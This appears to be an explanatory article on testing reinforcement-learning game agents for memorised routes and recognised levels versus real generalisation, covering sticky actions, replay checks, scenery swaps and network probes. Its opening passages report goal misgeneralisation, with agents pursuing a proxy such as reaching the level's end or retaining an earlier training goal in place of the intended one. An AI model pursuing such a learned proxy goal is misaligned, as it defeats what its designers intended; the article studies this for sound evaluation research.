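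In the Heist variant, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key worked well while keys were scarce. In the test, the agent sometimes even tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. In the choice between gem and line, however, neither option is a mistake, because training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered.

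In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agents went for the coin wherever it was in the level. Agents in Maze needed more variety in training and continued to rely on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

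Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training instead. Their proprietary method, ACE, collected images from levels with moved coins, derived two candidate goals and let a person choose between them. It then trained the agent for another 100,000 steps on such levels without using their rewards. The agent then got the coin 71.7 percent of the time, but this is not a zero-shot result because it had trained on the new kind of level.

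From the return alone, a wrong goal can look just like a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. One assumes that the agent is heading for some particular square, and the other that it follows a fixed rule linking what is directly in front of it to its next move. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent has a goal is

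$$p(\text{goal} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) + p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)}$$

In a grid of 400 squares, paths towards the goal's old position received a probability of 0.9999, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route received 0.07. The researchers generated these paths with hand-written rules rather than trained agents, and acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger games.

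The CoinRun agents' success on ordinary held-out levels was good evidence that they had learned to get through unfamiliar layouts, but no evidence that they would fetch a coin. The moved coin also satisfies Irpan and Song's condition for a fair test, because it is visible and fetching it is the best policy on every level. But as with the spiked enemy, nothing in training required the agent to learn the difference between fetching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

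### Goals left over from earlier training

Agents often train in stages, perhaps on easy levels and then hard ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied whether agents keep goals from an early stage after training on a later one.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through small generated mazes and reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object only. Another 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more. After training, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had shapes or colours that had never been a training goal.

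The agents could have behaved erratically here, since nothing in training had taught them to choose between objects. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where s is the object's score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the rest.

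After the second stage, the agent still preferred features of the first goal, even if the second goal did not share them. If the two goals did share a feature, such as colour, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the agent's preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history.

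Shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. The objects and training differed, so there may be no general rule about which feature influences an agent more. Either way, you can't tell from an agent's score on its latest goal what it does when another attractive object is present. If a Mario agent trained first on collecting coins and later on reaching the flag, a useful test level would put the coins and the flag in different directions.

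### Levels that are held out in name only

A held-out level may have a near-copy in the training set. Super Mario Bros. reuses several layouts. Stage 5-3 is a harder version of 1-3, for example, and 7-3 is a harder version of 2-3. An agent that had memorised 1-3 might get a long way through a held-out 5-3. The game has five such pairs, none of which includes stage 3-3. If researchers held out each stage in turn, ten of the 32 stages would have a near-copy in the training set. Holding out both stages of a pair avoids this.

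Generated levels can repeat too, because different seeds do not guarantee different layouts. Suppose a generator with billions of seeds really produces only M distinct layouts, all equally likely. With N training levels, the chance that a new level has the same layout as at least one of them is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^N$$

With 1,000 distinct layouts and 500 training levels, this is about 39 percent. With 100,000 layouts it is only 0.5 percent.

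Researchers can check for copies by comparing the tiles of each held-out level with those of every training level to find the closest match. If the agent clears the held-out levels that have close matches and fails the others, its average score overstates how well it generalises.

### Choosing the agent after seeing its score

A level can also stop being held out because of what the researchers do with its score. Suppose they save ten checkpoints and test each one once on the same 100 held-out levels. Each checkpoint has a true success rate of 60 percent, and their results vary independently. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of

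$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The best of ten such results averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate of 60 percent, so the top-scoring checkpoint will appear to succeed about 67.5 percent of the time. On 100 fresh levels, its expected success rate would be 60 percent.

The bias is worse with a single held-out level. If each checkpoint has a 10 percent chance of being able to clear it, these are the chances that at least one of them will:

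| Checkpoints tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Neighbouring checkpoints tend to behave alike, so the real chances are usually lower than these, but testing more checkpoints still makes a lucky pass more likely. A greedy agent in a game with no randomness will also repeat a lucky pass on every rerun, so only a different held-out level can show that the pass was lucky.

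Researchers can make the same mistake without comparing checkpoints. They might stop training when the agent first clears stage 3-3, or redesign the reward after each failure there until the agent succeeds. Validation levels guard against this too.

### Models that may already know the game

A pretrained model's original training data may include text about the game, or even images of the held-out level, whereas a network that starts with random weights has had no exposure to any level before training. This makes a held-out score harder to interpret for a system like Odysseus, the vision-language model that Shi and colleagues trained on five levels of Super Mario Land.

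Training raised the average distance travelled on those levels from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. GPT-5.4 reached 310 without special training. The trained model improved on the original by 41.5 percent on the five held-out levels and by 23.1 percent on the 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., a different game, tested from the start.

The Super Mario Bros. result shows some transfer to a new game, but a percentage improvement over a weak player can amount to little extra distance. The original model covered about 12 percent of the average training level in Super Mario Land. If it did equally well in Super Mario Bros., a 23.1 percent improvement would mean covering only about 14 percent of a level.

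Part of the gain could also come from a habit of running right. The training reward was the distance moved to the right, which would encourage this habit in any Mario game. As evidence against this explanation, Shi and colleagues show an episode in which the original model keeps pressing "right" and runs into an enemy, while the trained model jumps over it. That looks like better timing, but comparing the trained model with an agent that always takes the same action on the same 32 levels would be stronger evidence than one example.

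"Unseen" can also mean several things for a pretrained model:

| What the researchers kept the level out of | What the model may still have met |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Frames of the level in earlier fine-tuning |
| All of their own training | Videos, maps and walkthroughs in the pretraining data |
| Pretraining as well | Similar levels in other games |

The five held-out levels of Super Mario Land fit the top row because the fine-tuning frames came from all ten levels. The Super Mario Bros. levels fit the middle row. Shi and colleagues did not train on them, but the game came out in 1985, and people have published maps and walkthroughs of it for decades.

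Shi and colleagues also trained a version without the walkthrough frames. It covered 1,355 on the training levels, close to the full system's 1,512, so most of the improvement on those levels did not depend on the frames. The original model may also have contained little information about the game, since it sometimes had trouble distinguishing Mario from the enemies.

### Does prior exposure help?

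*lmgame-Bench* (2025) directly tests whether models remember Super Mario Bros. by giving them shuffled frames from stage 1-1 and asking for the correct order. Only a few models did moderately well, and they were not reliably better at playing the game. The test deliberately excludes general knowledge, such as the fact that a question-mark block may contain a mushroom. That seems right, because this knowledge helps on every Mario level and does not reveal what comes next in stage 1-1.

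Results on the same benchmark differed for Ace Attorney, a courtroom game that depends on text, where models whose answers resembled published fan transcripts scored higher. The link disappeared after the researchers disguised names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason through their answers. A model that remembers a transcript can reuse its answers, whereas remembering what a pit looks like isn't enough to time a jump.

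Even knowledge of a game gained from text does not always help a model play it. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked two models ten questions about particular moments in adventure games. GPT-4o showed signs of prior exposure, along with invented details, in three of its answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed none, but Claude was the better player. In one case, GPT-4o knew something specific about the game but failed to act on it. Ten questions and two models are too few to estimate how often such knowledge fails to help.

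### New games and private levels

Some benchmark designers try to avoid the problem by using games that models are unlikely to know. For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 12 new games and tested whether a model could name them from screenshots. The model recognised none of them, but it recognised every game in *lmgame-Bench* and *Orak*. It could still describe the mechanics of half the new games. Their rules had not necessarily leaked, since a screenshot of platforms and obstacles gives a fairly good idea of what the player has to do.

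Lin and colleagues also had language models write short playing guides for themselves over several rounds of practice. A separate model rejected any guide that contained a memorised map. The researchers then tested the guides on held-out variants of each game. Improvement on the original version did not reliably predict improvement on the variants. Held-out levels are therefore still needed within a new game, even though using a new game reduces the risk of prior exposure.

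*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used two fan-made Pokémon games with little documentation. Leading models answered questions about the official Pokémon Red almost perfectly, but got fewer than 30 percent right when asked how to progress through the fan-made games. An agent built for the benchmark failed to obtain its first Pokémon in either fan-made game. Missing knowledge may not be the main reason it failed, because models also struggled with basic navigation and interaction in the benchmark's shorter tasks, some of which were set in official games.

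Another approach is to keep the test levels private, as Ning and colleagues did with 17 of their puzzle games. Once designers publish a game, later models may train on recordings of people playing it. Private levels can stay unseen for longer, but every test shows the model images of them. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the organisers lose control of those images, so they need either an agreement that the developer won't train on them or fresh levels for each round.

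## Checking whether the agent replays stored actions

Held-out scores don't show whether an agent is replaying stored actions or recognising levels. Researchers can often find out by slightly disturbing the timing on a training level. An agent that repeats a stored sequence will continue it unchanged and start to miss its jumps, while one that uses the screen may adjust.

### Beating a game without looking

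A sequence of actions that beats a deterministic game once will beat it every time. Atari programmers tried to make their games unpredictable. Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (2015) that the console's random-number generators started from a fixed value but often advanced on every frame, including during the title screen. People never press start after exactly the same delay, so each game was different for them. A computer agent can start on the same frame every time, which removes the randomness.

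The Brute, which beat DQN at Asterix, exploits this by building a tree of everything it has tried, as Machado and colleagues explain. Each node is a history h of the actions and images so far. The images add nothing, because the actions already determine them. After each episode, the Brute works back along the path it played and updates its estimate for each action a:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

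Here r is the immediate reward, h′ is the history after taking a, and untried actions count as minus infinity. (This leaves out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.) The estimate is the best total the Brute has achieved after that action, and in a deterministic game it can always collect that total again. In the next episode, the Brute follows the best path so far, with an occasional random action in case another path is better.

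The time and memory needed for a blind search can grow very quickly. The Frogger search in *Frog Soup* (2025) took 23 minutes to get the frog one block further across the water, and ran out of memory before reaching the next point.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, a better-organised search that gets much better results. It keeps an archive of promising game states and the best action sequence leading to each. It restores one of these states, tries random actions and adds any new states to the archive. The resulting sequences beat average human scores in all 55 Atari games tested. A superhuman score in a deterministic game is therefore no evidence that the agent uses what is on the screen to choose its actions.

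### JERK, a blind Sonic player

The Sonic benchmark includes a scripted agent called JERK, for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", which ignores the images. It runs right for 100 steps at a time, jumping at random. If its reward has not risen in that time, it goes left for 70 steps, jumping periodically, and then tries again. After each such episode, it stores the actions up to the point where the total reward was highest.

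At the start of an episode, JERK either explores in this way or replays the stored sequence with the best average reward. The chance of a replay starts at 25 percent and reaches 100 percent three quarters of the way through JERK's million steps on the level.

On the 11 held-out acts, JERK scored 1,904, compared with 1,489 for PPO trained from scratch on the same acts. Nichol and colleagues attribute this to JERK's perfect memory and an exploration strategy tailored to the game. JERK also beat joint PPO, which had first trained on the other 47 levels, on three of the 11 acts. On Hydrocity Act 1, JERK scored 2,613 and joint PPO scored 1,250.

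JERK practises on each test level and has no stored sequence for a level it has never played, so its results are not zero-shot. It is still a useful baseline when agents practise on the test level. An agent could get PPO's lower score whether it used the screen well or ignored it.

### Recording an agent and playing it back

To check a trained agent for action replay, researchers can compare it with a recording of itself:

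1. Reset the game to a known state, fix all the random seeds and let the agent play a training level that it clears reliably. Save the action it chooses at every decision.
2. Reset the game and feed it the saved actions, ignoring the screen. The return should match exactly.
3. Add a small disturbance, then run both the live agent and the recording many times, with the same random disturbances for each.
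4. Compare their success rates, and also the actions they choose.

The second step only checks that the test setup works. In a deterministic level, replaying the actions from any successful attempt will succeed again. For example, if an expert human clears the level by watching and reacting to every enemy, a recording of the expert's button presses will clear it too. A successful blind replay therefore does not show that the agent memorised its actions.

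A failed replay does not rule out memorisation either, because the game may not be fully deterministic. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) notes that the Atari emulator fills its memory at random, using a seed from the system clock. In *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021), two search methods that should have agreed gave different results for 10 of 103 games, even after a patch had fixed most of the problems with determinism.

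The evidence comes from the third and fourth steps:

| Live agent, disturbed | Recording, disturbed | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the level | Fails | The agent uses the screen to correct its play |
| Fails | Fails | Possible action replay, but also a fragile policy or too strong a disturbance |
| Clears the level | Clears the level | The level tolerates these errors, so the test is uninformative |
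| Fails | Clears the level | The agent uses the screen, and the unfamiliar images put it off |

If both fail, the agent's actions can help explain why. A replaying agent chooses the same actions at the same decisions as the recording, however far behind the character has fallen. An agent that reads the screen soon departs from the recording, even if its new choices are bad, like those of the racing drones that met an extra gate. Training another agent with the disturbance switched on also helps, because if that agent clears the level, the disturbance has not made it impossible.

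An agent that uses the on-screen timer as a clock would also appear to be replaying stored actions in this test. Pong may offer a subtler case. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes a trained agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, yet saliency maps showed it attending to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. The paper attributes this to the ball and opponent moving in a completely predictable way. Delaying some of the paddle's movements would show whether the agent can still find the ball.

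When both the live agent and the recording clear the level, the level may require little timing. Hausknecht and Stone point out that repeating actions has no effect on a policy that only ever presses one button. Controllers that use no sensors can also do surprisingly well at some other tasks. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved simulated robots with simple oscillators, which used no sensors and performed respectably in all five environments. When sensors became noisy or failed, the trained agents were more likely to get worse than the oscillators, which had no sensors to disrupt. Adding noise to the image is therefore the wrong disturbance here, because it can only hurt agents that use the image.

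### Sticky actions, step by step

The standard disturbance for Atari is sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues introduced. On every frame, the game has a fixed probability ς, usually 0.25, of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the action it executed on the previous frame. If the agent chooses a_t on frame t, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

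Suppose a character is running right and the agent switches to "jump", a choice that lasts for four frames. The jump starts on time with a probability of 75 percent. Otherwise the character keeps running for a frame and the game draws again:

| Start of the jump | Probability |
|---|---|
| On time | 75% |
| One frame late | 18.8% |
| Two frames late | 4.7% |
| Three frames late | 1.2% |
| Not within these four frames | 0.4% |

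Repeating an action makes no difference while the agent keeps choosing the same one, so only changes of action matter. A sequence with 40 changes runs exactly as recorded with probability

$$0.75^{40} \approx 0.00001$$

or about 1 in 100,000. On average, ten of the 40 changes come late.

A recording doesn't have to run exactly as before to succeed, though. If only five of the changes need perfect timing and nothing else goes wrong, it will still succeed about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). Small errors in the character's position can add up over a long level, but running into a wall may cancel them. Researchers should therefore measure how often the recording fails rather than assume it will.

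Sticky actions disrupt an agent fairly little if it can react. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. An agent that sees a move continuing for too long can send "do nothing", which will probably take effect before the character reaches the edge. A random delay that the agent cannot interrupt would make a fall more likely.

The Sonic benchmark uses a milder version called sticky frame skip. Each action normally lasts four frames and has a 25 percent chance of starting late, always by one frame (a sixtieth of a second). JERK scored 1,904 points under these conditions, so blind replay is still useful when the disturbance is mild. JERK also averages the reward over repeated replays, which favours sequences that still work when a button press is late.

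Both methods change only what the agent's character does. *STORI* (2025) explains that this randomness affects only the parts of the game the agent's actions can influence. An enemy that patrols on a fixed schedule still follows it, so an agent could still rely on having memorised that schedule.

### Random starts and random actions

Testers can also vary the start. Many Atari tests begin each game with a random number of "do nothing" actions, between 0 and 30. This defeats a single stored sequence in some games, but Machado and colleagues note that it has no effect in Freeway. It would also do little in a platform level whose only obstacles are pits, because the pits don't move while the character waits. Starting the character a few steps further along would be a better test there.

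After the start, the game is still deterministic, so an algorithm like the Brute can learn a separate sequence of actions for each starting point. Starting from random moments in a human's game gives more variety, but someone has to choose those moments, and the scores may not be comparable. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score the full 21 points.

Hausknecht and Stone compared three disturbances on two agents across 61 Atari games. They already knew that the first agent memorised action sequences. The second had learned with 0.5 percent of its actions chosen at random, which lowered its scores but made it more tolerant of randomness. An ideal disturbance would lower the first agent's scores without affecting the second's.

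Random starts, here with up to 499 "do nothing" actions, changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero anyway. But they also considerably worsened the second agent's performance. Replacing actions with random ones disrupted the memorising agent even at a rate of 0.5 percent. Repeating actions disrupted the memorising agent just as well and had very little effect on the other agent, which makes it the best of the three methods for detecting replayed actions.

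### How scores changed under sticky actions

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions, using a repeat probability of 0.25. These are their average scores:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
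| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96 percent of its score in Asterix and 90 percent in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores hardly changed. The DQN agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them, so their scores show that DQN can learn to play about as well when replay is unreliable. They don't show whether DQN had been replaying actions in the deterministic games, or how an agent trained in a deterministic game would cope with a sudden delay. Hausknecht and Stone's experiment answers that last kind of question, because they disturbed agents that had already finished learning.

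Machado and colleagues found lower scores than in earlier publications in only three of 60 games (Breakout, Gopher and Pong). Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) report in *Dopamine* that sticky actions typically reduced the scores of DQN and Rainbow in their comparisons, although Rainbow improved in Space Invaders. Rainbow outscored DQN with or without sticky actions. A modest drop is therefore normal and is not by itself a sign of replay.

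Training with sticky actions can turn stored action sequences into a policy that responds to the game. Ecoffet and colleagues trained neural networks with sticky actions in 11 difficult Atari games, using Go-Explore's sequences as demonstrations. The networks matched or beat the original sequences in eight games. The score rose from 24,758 to 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge but fell from 13,385 to 7,588 in Gravitar.

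Software packages still differ in their default repeat probability. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, it is 25 percent in the current "v5" Atari games and zero in the "v4" versions, which many researchers still use. EnvPool also defaults to zero. Anyone who reports an Atari score should state which setting they used in training and which in testing.

### Memorisation that survives the disturbance

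An agent that reads the screen to recognise a level can pass all of these checks. The agent described earlier jumps over a pit when a brown hill slides off the left edge of the screen. If a sticky action holds the character back, the hill disappears later, so the agent jumps later and clears the pit. A character replaying the recorded actions falls in. The comparison correctly shows that the agent is using the screen, but the agent would still fail on a held-out level with the pit in a different place.

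The check catches an agent that uses the first image to identify the level and then plays a stored sequence without looking again. But it can miss an agent that keeps looking for familiar landmarks as it goes, because small delays do little to disrupt that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that neither sticky actions nor random starts reliably prevented or exposed memorisation in their mazes.

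## Checking whether the agent recognises its training levels

Tests for action replay can miss an agent that recognises its training levels. To detect recognition, researchers have to change where the agent starts or what it sees, or check whether its network encodes which level it is in.

### Why training does not remove the habit

Suppose that on training level c the agent can work out the right action in two ways. One rule, u, uses the layout (a pit is close). The other, v_c, uses the scenery (the brown hill has just left the screen) and works only on this level. If the action is a number, such as how far to push a joystick, the network can blend the two:

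$$a = \alpha\, u(\text{layout}) + (1-\alpha)\, v_c(\text{scenery})$$

Both rules give the same action on level c, so the return is the same for every value of α, and the reward does not move α towards 1. On a new level, v_c gives wrong actions, and the blend is wrong to the extent that it includes them.

Song and colleagues studied this kind of blend in a control problem simple enough to analyse. For a one-step version, they proved that gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, cannot remove the part that depends on irrelevant inputs. In experiments with a longer version, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

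More training levels make the scenery less useful, because the network needs a separate rule for each level. But training PPO's critic favours recognising the level. The critic has to predict future reward, and the same obstacle can come before an easy stretch in one level and a hard one in another. If the return is 9 in one level and 3 in the other, a critic that cannot distinguish them does best by predicting 6, with a squared error of 9 each time. A critic that uses the scenery to distinguish the levels can reduce the error to zero. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) shows that perfect predictions on the training levels generally require the network to identify the level. The critic usually shares most of its layers with the policy, which can then use the same information to choose actions.

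### Measuring how much a network can memorise

Scrambled rewards show how many levels a network can memorise when it has no general rule to learn. In the mazes with random reward signs, Zhang and colleagues found that training scores fell when the number of mazes rose from 1,000 to 10,000, but stayed well above the negative score expected of an untrained agent. They also compared three types of network:

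| Network | Training return, 10,000 scrambled mazes | Held-out return after 100 ordinary mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Convolutional | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Larger convolutional | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The larger convolutional network was the best at memorising scrambled mazes and also generalised best from ordinary ones. A network that can memorise well therefore won't necessarily rely on memory when it can learn a general rule. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, which suits a game where an object has the same value wherever it appears.

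Zhang, Ballas and Pineau ran a similar test on control tasks, where rewards usually change smoothly. They divided the possible states into three regions and, with a chosen probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each random seed always produced the same multipliers. With a single training seed, agents learned the scrambled rewards in Cartpole (balancing a pole) and Thrower (throwing a ball at a target). With 100 seeds, they mostly learned the original task, though performance in Cartpole collapsed once every region was scrambled.

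Cartpole is an awkward game for this test. Any agent that keeps the pole up to collect more scrambled reward will also do well on the original task, so its score cannot show which reward it learned.

Song and colleagues removed the useful part of the image instead of scrambling the reward. In their artificial images, one half followed the same rule on every level, while the other half varied from level to level. An agent that saw only the second half could succeed only by memorising what it looked like on each level. In one such task, Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could memorise two but not five, and a larger IMPALA network could not memorise even two. The order is reversed for generalisation in CoinRun, where the larger IMPALA network does best.

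Tests with scrambled levels show whether a network can memorise when it has no alternative, but they cannot show whether a particular agent did so in the ordinary game. They are useful as a control because, if the same network can master scrambled levels with the same training budget, its high score on the ordinary training levels is not evidence that it learned the rules.

### Starting the agent off its usual path

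Researchers can test a trained agent directly by placing it somewhere on a training level that it would not normally reach. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three maze agents:

- **Trained on 10 mazes.** From its usual start, the agent collected everything of value in a training maze. From a new start in the same maze, it stayed in one corner for all 200 steps and kept trying to walk into walls.
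- **Trained on 10,000 mazes.** From that same new start, the agent reached the exit object within about ten steps, although it skipped one of the two valuable objects.
- **Trained on 1,000 mazes with scrambled rewards.** The agent moved around easily from a new start and collected the objects that were valuable in that maze, which it could know only from memory.

The new start revealed memorisation in the first agent but not in the third, which had memorised what each object was worth but had also learned to navigate. Zhang and colleagues picked these mazes by hand as illustrations. In their wider results from mazes without internal walls, agents that failed on new mazes still scored well from random starts on training mazes.

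Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, explain how an agent's own behaviour can create a misleading cue. In their Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals the agent should visit. The agent can remember the signal, but after some training it always takes the upper path for green and the lower for purple. Its position then reveals the colour, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

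For the test, Suau and colleagues added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. PPO agents' returns in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on fixed routes. After a slip, they could no longer choose the correct goal.

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the part of situation s that the agent's network uses, such as its position. One form of the definition is

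$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

The left side is the reward for action a when the agent reaches that position by following its own policy π. On the right, "do" means someone places the agent there, regardless of what happened earlier. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route always earns +1, while one placed there could earn +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The difference appears only when something other than the agent's policy determines its position, so the test has to move the agent.

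The problem can occur even when the agent can see everything it needs. In another of Suau and colleagues' mazes, the observation includes the agent's row, but the best route never enters the bottom row. PPO agents learned to ignore which row they were in and failed when a diversion sent them to the bottom one. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from failures in a changed environment, because here the environment is the same and the agent has only left its usual path.

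DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, did well in all three of Suau and colleagues' mazes. But in the Frozen T-Maze, it had the same problem as PPO when its store held 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, because those steps came from nearly identical routes. Replacing 20 percent of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the problem in that maze, but random actions did not always prevent it in another. The mazes are deliberately simple grids, so the results show how such habits form but not how common they are in larger games.

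### Testing nearby states in Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested DQN agents in Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points by covering the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The researchers produced unfamiliar but possible states in three ways:

1. Let the agent play for 100 to 900 steps, make it take 10 or 20 random actions, then return control to it.
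2. Let a different trained agent play first, then hand over in the middle of the game.
3. Hand over in the middle of a recorded human game.

They also built their own version of Amidar to create starting states the agent could never have reached. They moved the player, removed or shifted enemies, added a line to the grid or filled in up to four lines. Filling in a line brings the level closer to completion, but in one example a single filled line cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. After changes like this or from a new starting position, the agent often stood still and sometimes lost without covering a single line.

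To check whether the altered games were harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each type of change. The agent trained with lines already filled in earned 77 percent of the original agent's normal reward, and the one trained with random starting positions earned 90 percent. Difficulty therefore cannot explain the original agent's collapse in those tests. But the agent trained with one to four enemies removed earned only 14 percent. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so its training must have gone badly for some other reason, and we can learn little about the original agent from that comparison.

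Witty and colleagues also compared the reward the network predicted, v̂(s), with the reward the agent went on to collect, v_π(s):

$$\text{value error}(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

On the agent's usual path, the network's prediction errors were small and centred on zero. In the unfamiliar states, it consistently overestimated the score. Prediction error is a useful measure in states where no agent could earn much reward, because an agent can score badly there and still predict its score correctly.

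Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward in the edited games and after human starts. Longer training slightly reduced performance in the edited games, even though it improved the normal score.

### Swapping the scenery

An agent that recognises levels by their scenery should react when the scenery changes. The simplest test is to cover a cue, such as the timer, with a black rectangle while a trained agent plays. But the rectangle is itself unfamiliar and could disrupt an agent that never used the timer. Covering the cue throughout training, as Song and colleagues did in Sonic, avoids this problem but requires training new agents, so it cannot show what an existing agent relies on.

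A better test for an existing agent is to put the scenery of one training level behind the layout of another. The agent has seen both before, but not together. If it recognises levels by their scenery, it should make the moves it learned for the level the scenery came from. For example, it might jump where that level has a pit, even though the ground is now flat. There is no reason to expect those particular mistakes from an agent that is merely confused by the new combination. The equivalent test for a timer is to move it forward by a few seconds and see whether the agent jumps early.

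Garcin and colleagues describe a similar test in *DRED*, using small mazes where blue tiles lead to the goal. The agent sees only the squares next to it. One training maze has a shortcut that doesn't follow the tiles. The agent's first view of a test maze can be the same as in that training maze, even though the goal is elsewhere. An agent that has memorised the shortcut will probably try it again, while one that follows blue tiles will find the goal.

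Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect an agent's choices, are less conclusive. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) give an example from Pong in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle. The maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a good player, but performance drops when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves.

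### Rearranging the game or making it easier

Blüml and colleagues changed Atari games by editing the console's memory while the games ran. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Many should make the game easier. One version of Freeway has cars that never move, and one version of Kangaroo has no monkeys or falling coconuts. Others rearrange familiar parts, for instance by giving Ms. Pac-Man a new maze or shifting the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

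The researchers tested agents on 15 variations and compared them with about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played its variation. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. With the random-play score subtracted, IMPALA, the best of the standard image-based agents, lost more than half its score on ten of them. The other image-based agents did worse. All of them had trained with sticky actions, which evidently did not prevent these drops in score.

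The human scores make it unlikely that the variations are harder, although people played them last and had more practice by then. People also knew before they started that a stationary car is easy to avoid. The agents had never seen stationary cars, so a failure in Freeway shows that their skill depended on moving traffic, but it doesn't show that they had memorised a route.

The new Ms. Pac-Man maze is the closest to a held-out level. People's scores fell there too, although much less than the agents' did, so the new maze may be harder. Blüml and colleagues suggest instead that the players may have been tired or may have learned a safe route through the first maze. This variation needs the same control as the edited Amidar games, an agent trained on the new maze.

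Some agents in the study received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. An agent that cannot see the scenery can still recognise a situation from a familiar arrangement of objects.

### Reading the level from the network

Researchers can also look for level identity in the network's internal activity, using a small classifier called a probe:

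1. Run the agent on its training levels and record the activity of a late layer at each step, along with the level.
2. Train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted activity values, to name the level from one part of the recordings.
3. Test it on episodes from the other part, and compare its accuracy with chance.
4. Repeat the test with an untrained network, whose activity also carries some information about the picture.

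In *DRED*, Garcin and colleagues did this for PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Their classifier identified the correct level 49 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 35 percent when they trained the agent more often on levels where the critic's predictions were poor, and to 19 percent when they favoured levels that were hard to identify.

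Across games and training methods, the amount of information in the network about which level the agent was playing had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap. This makes it a useful warning sign, especially since measuring it requires no held-out levels. But the method with the least level information and the smallest gap also had the worst held-out scores, because its agents had learned less overall.

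A classifier can identify the level even when the agent has learned exactly the right rule. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The ideal policy needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", but the proportion of defective parts can differ between levels. Suppose 10 percent are defective in level A and 50 percent in level B, and each level is equally common. A classifier that guesses A whenever it sees "accept" and B whenever it sees "reject" will be right with probability

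$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

It beats chance by 20 percentage points, even though the agent uses no information about the level when it makes a decision.

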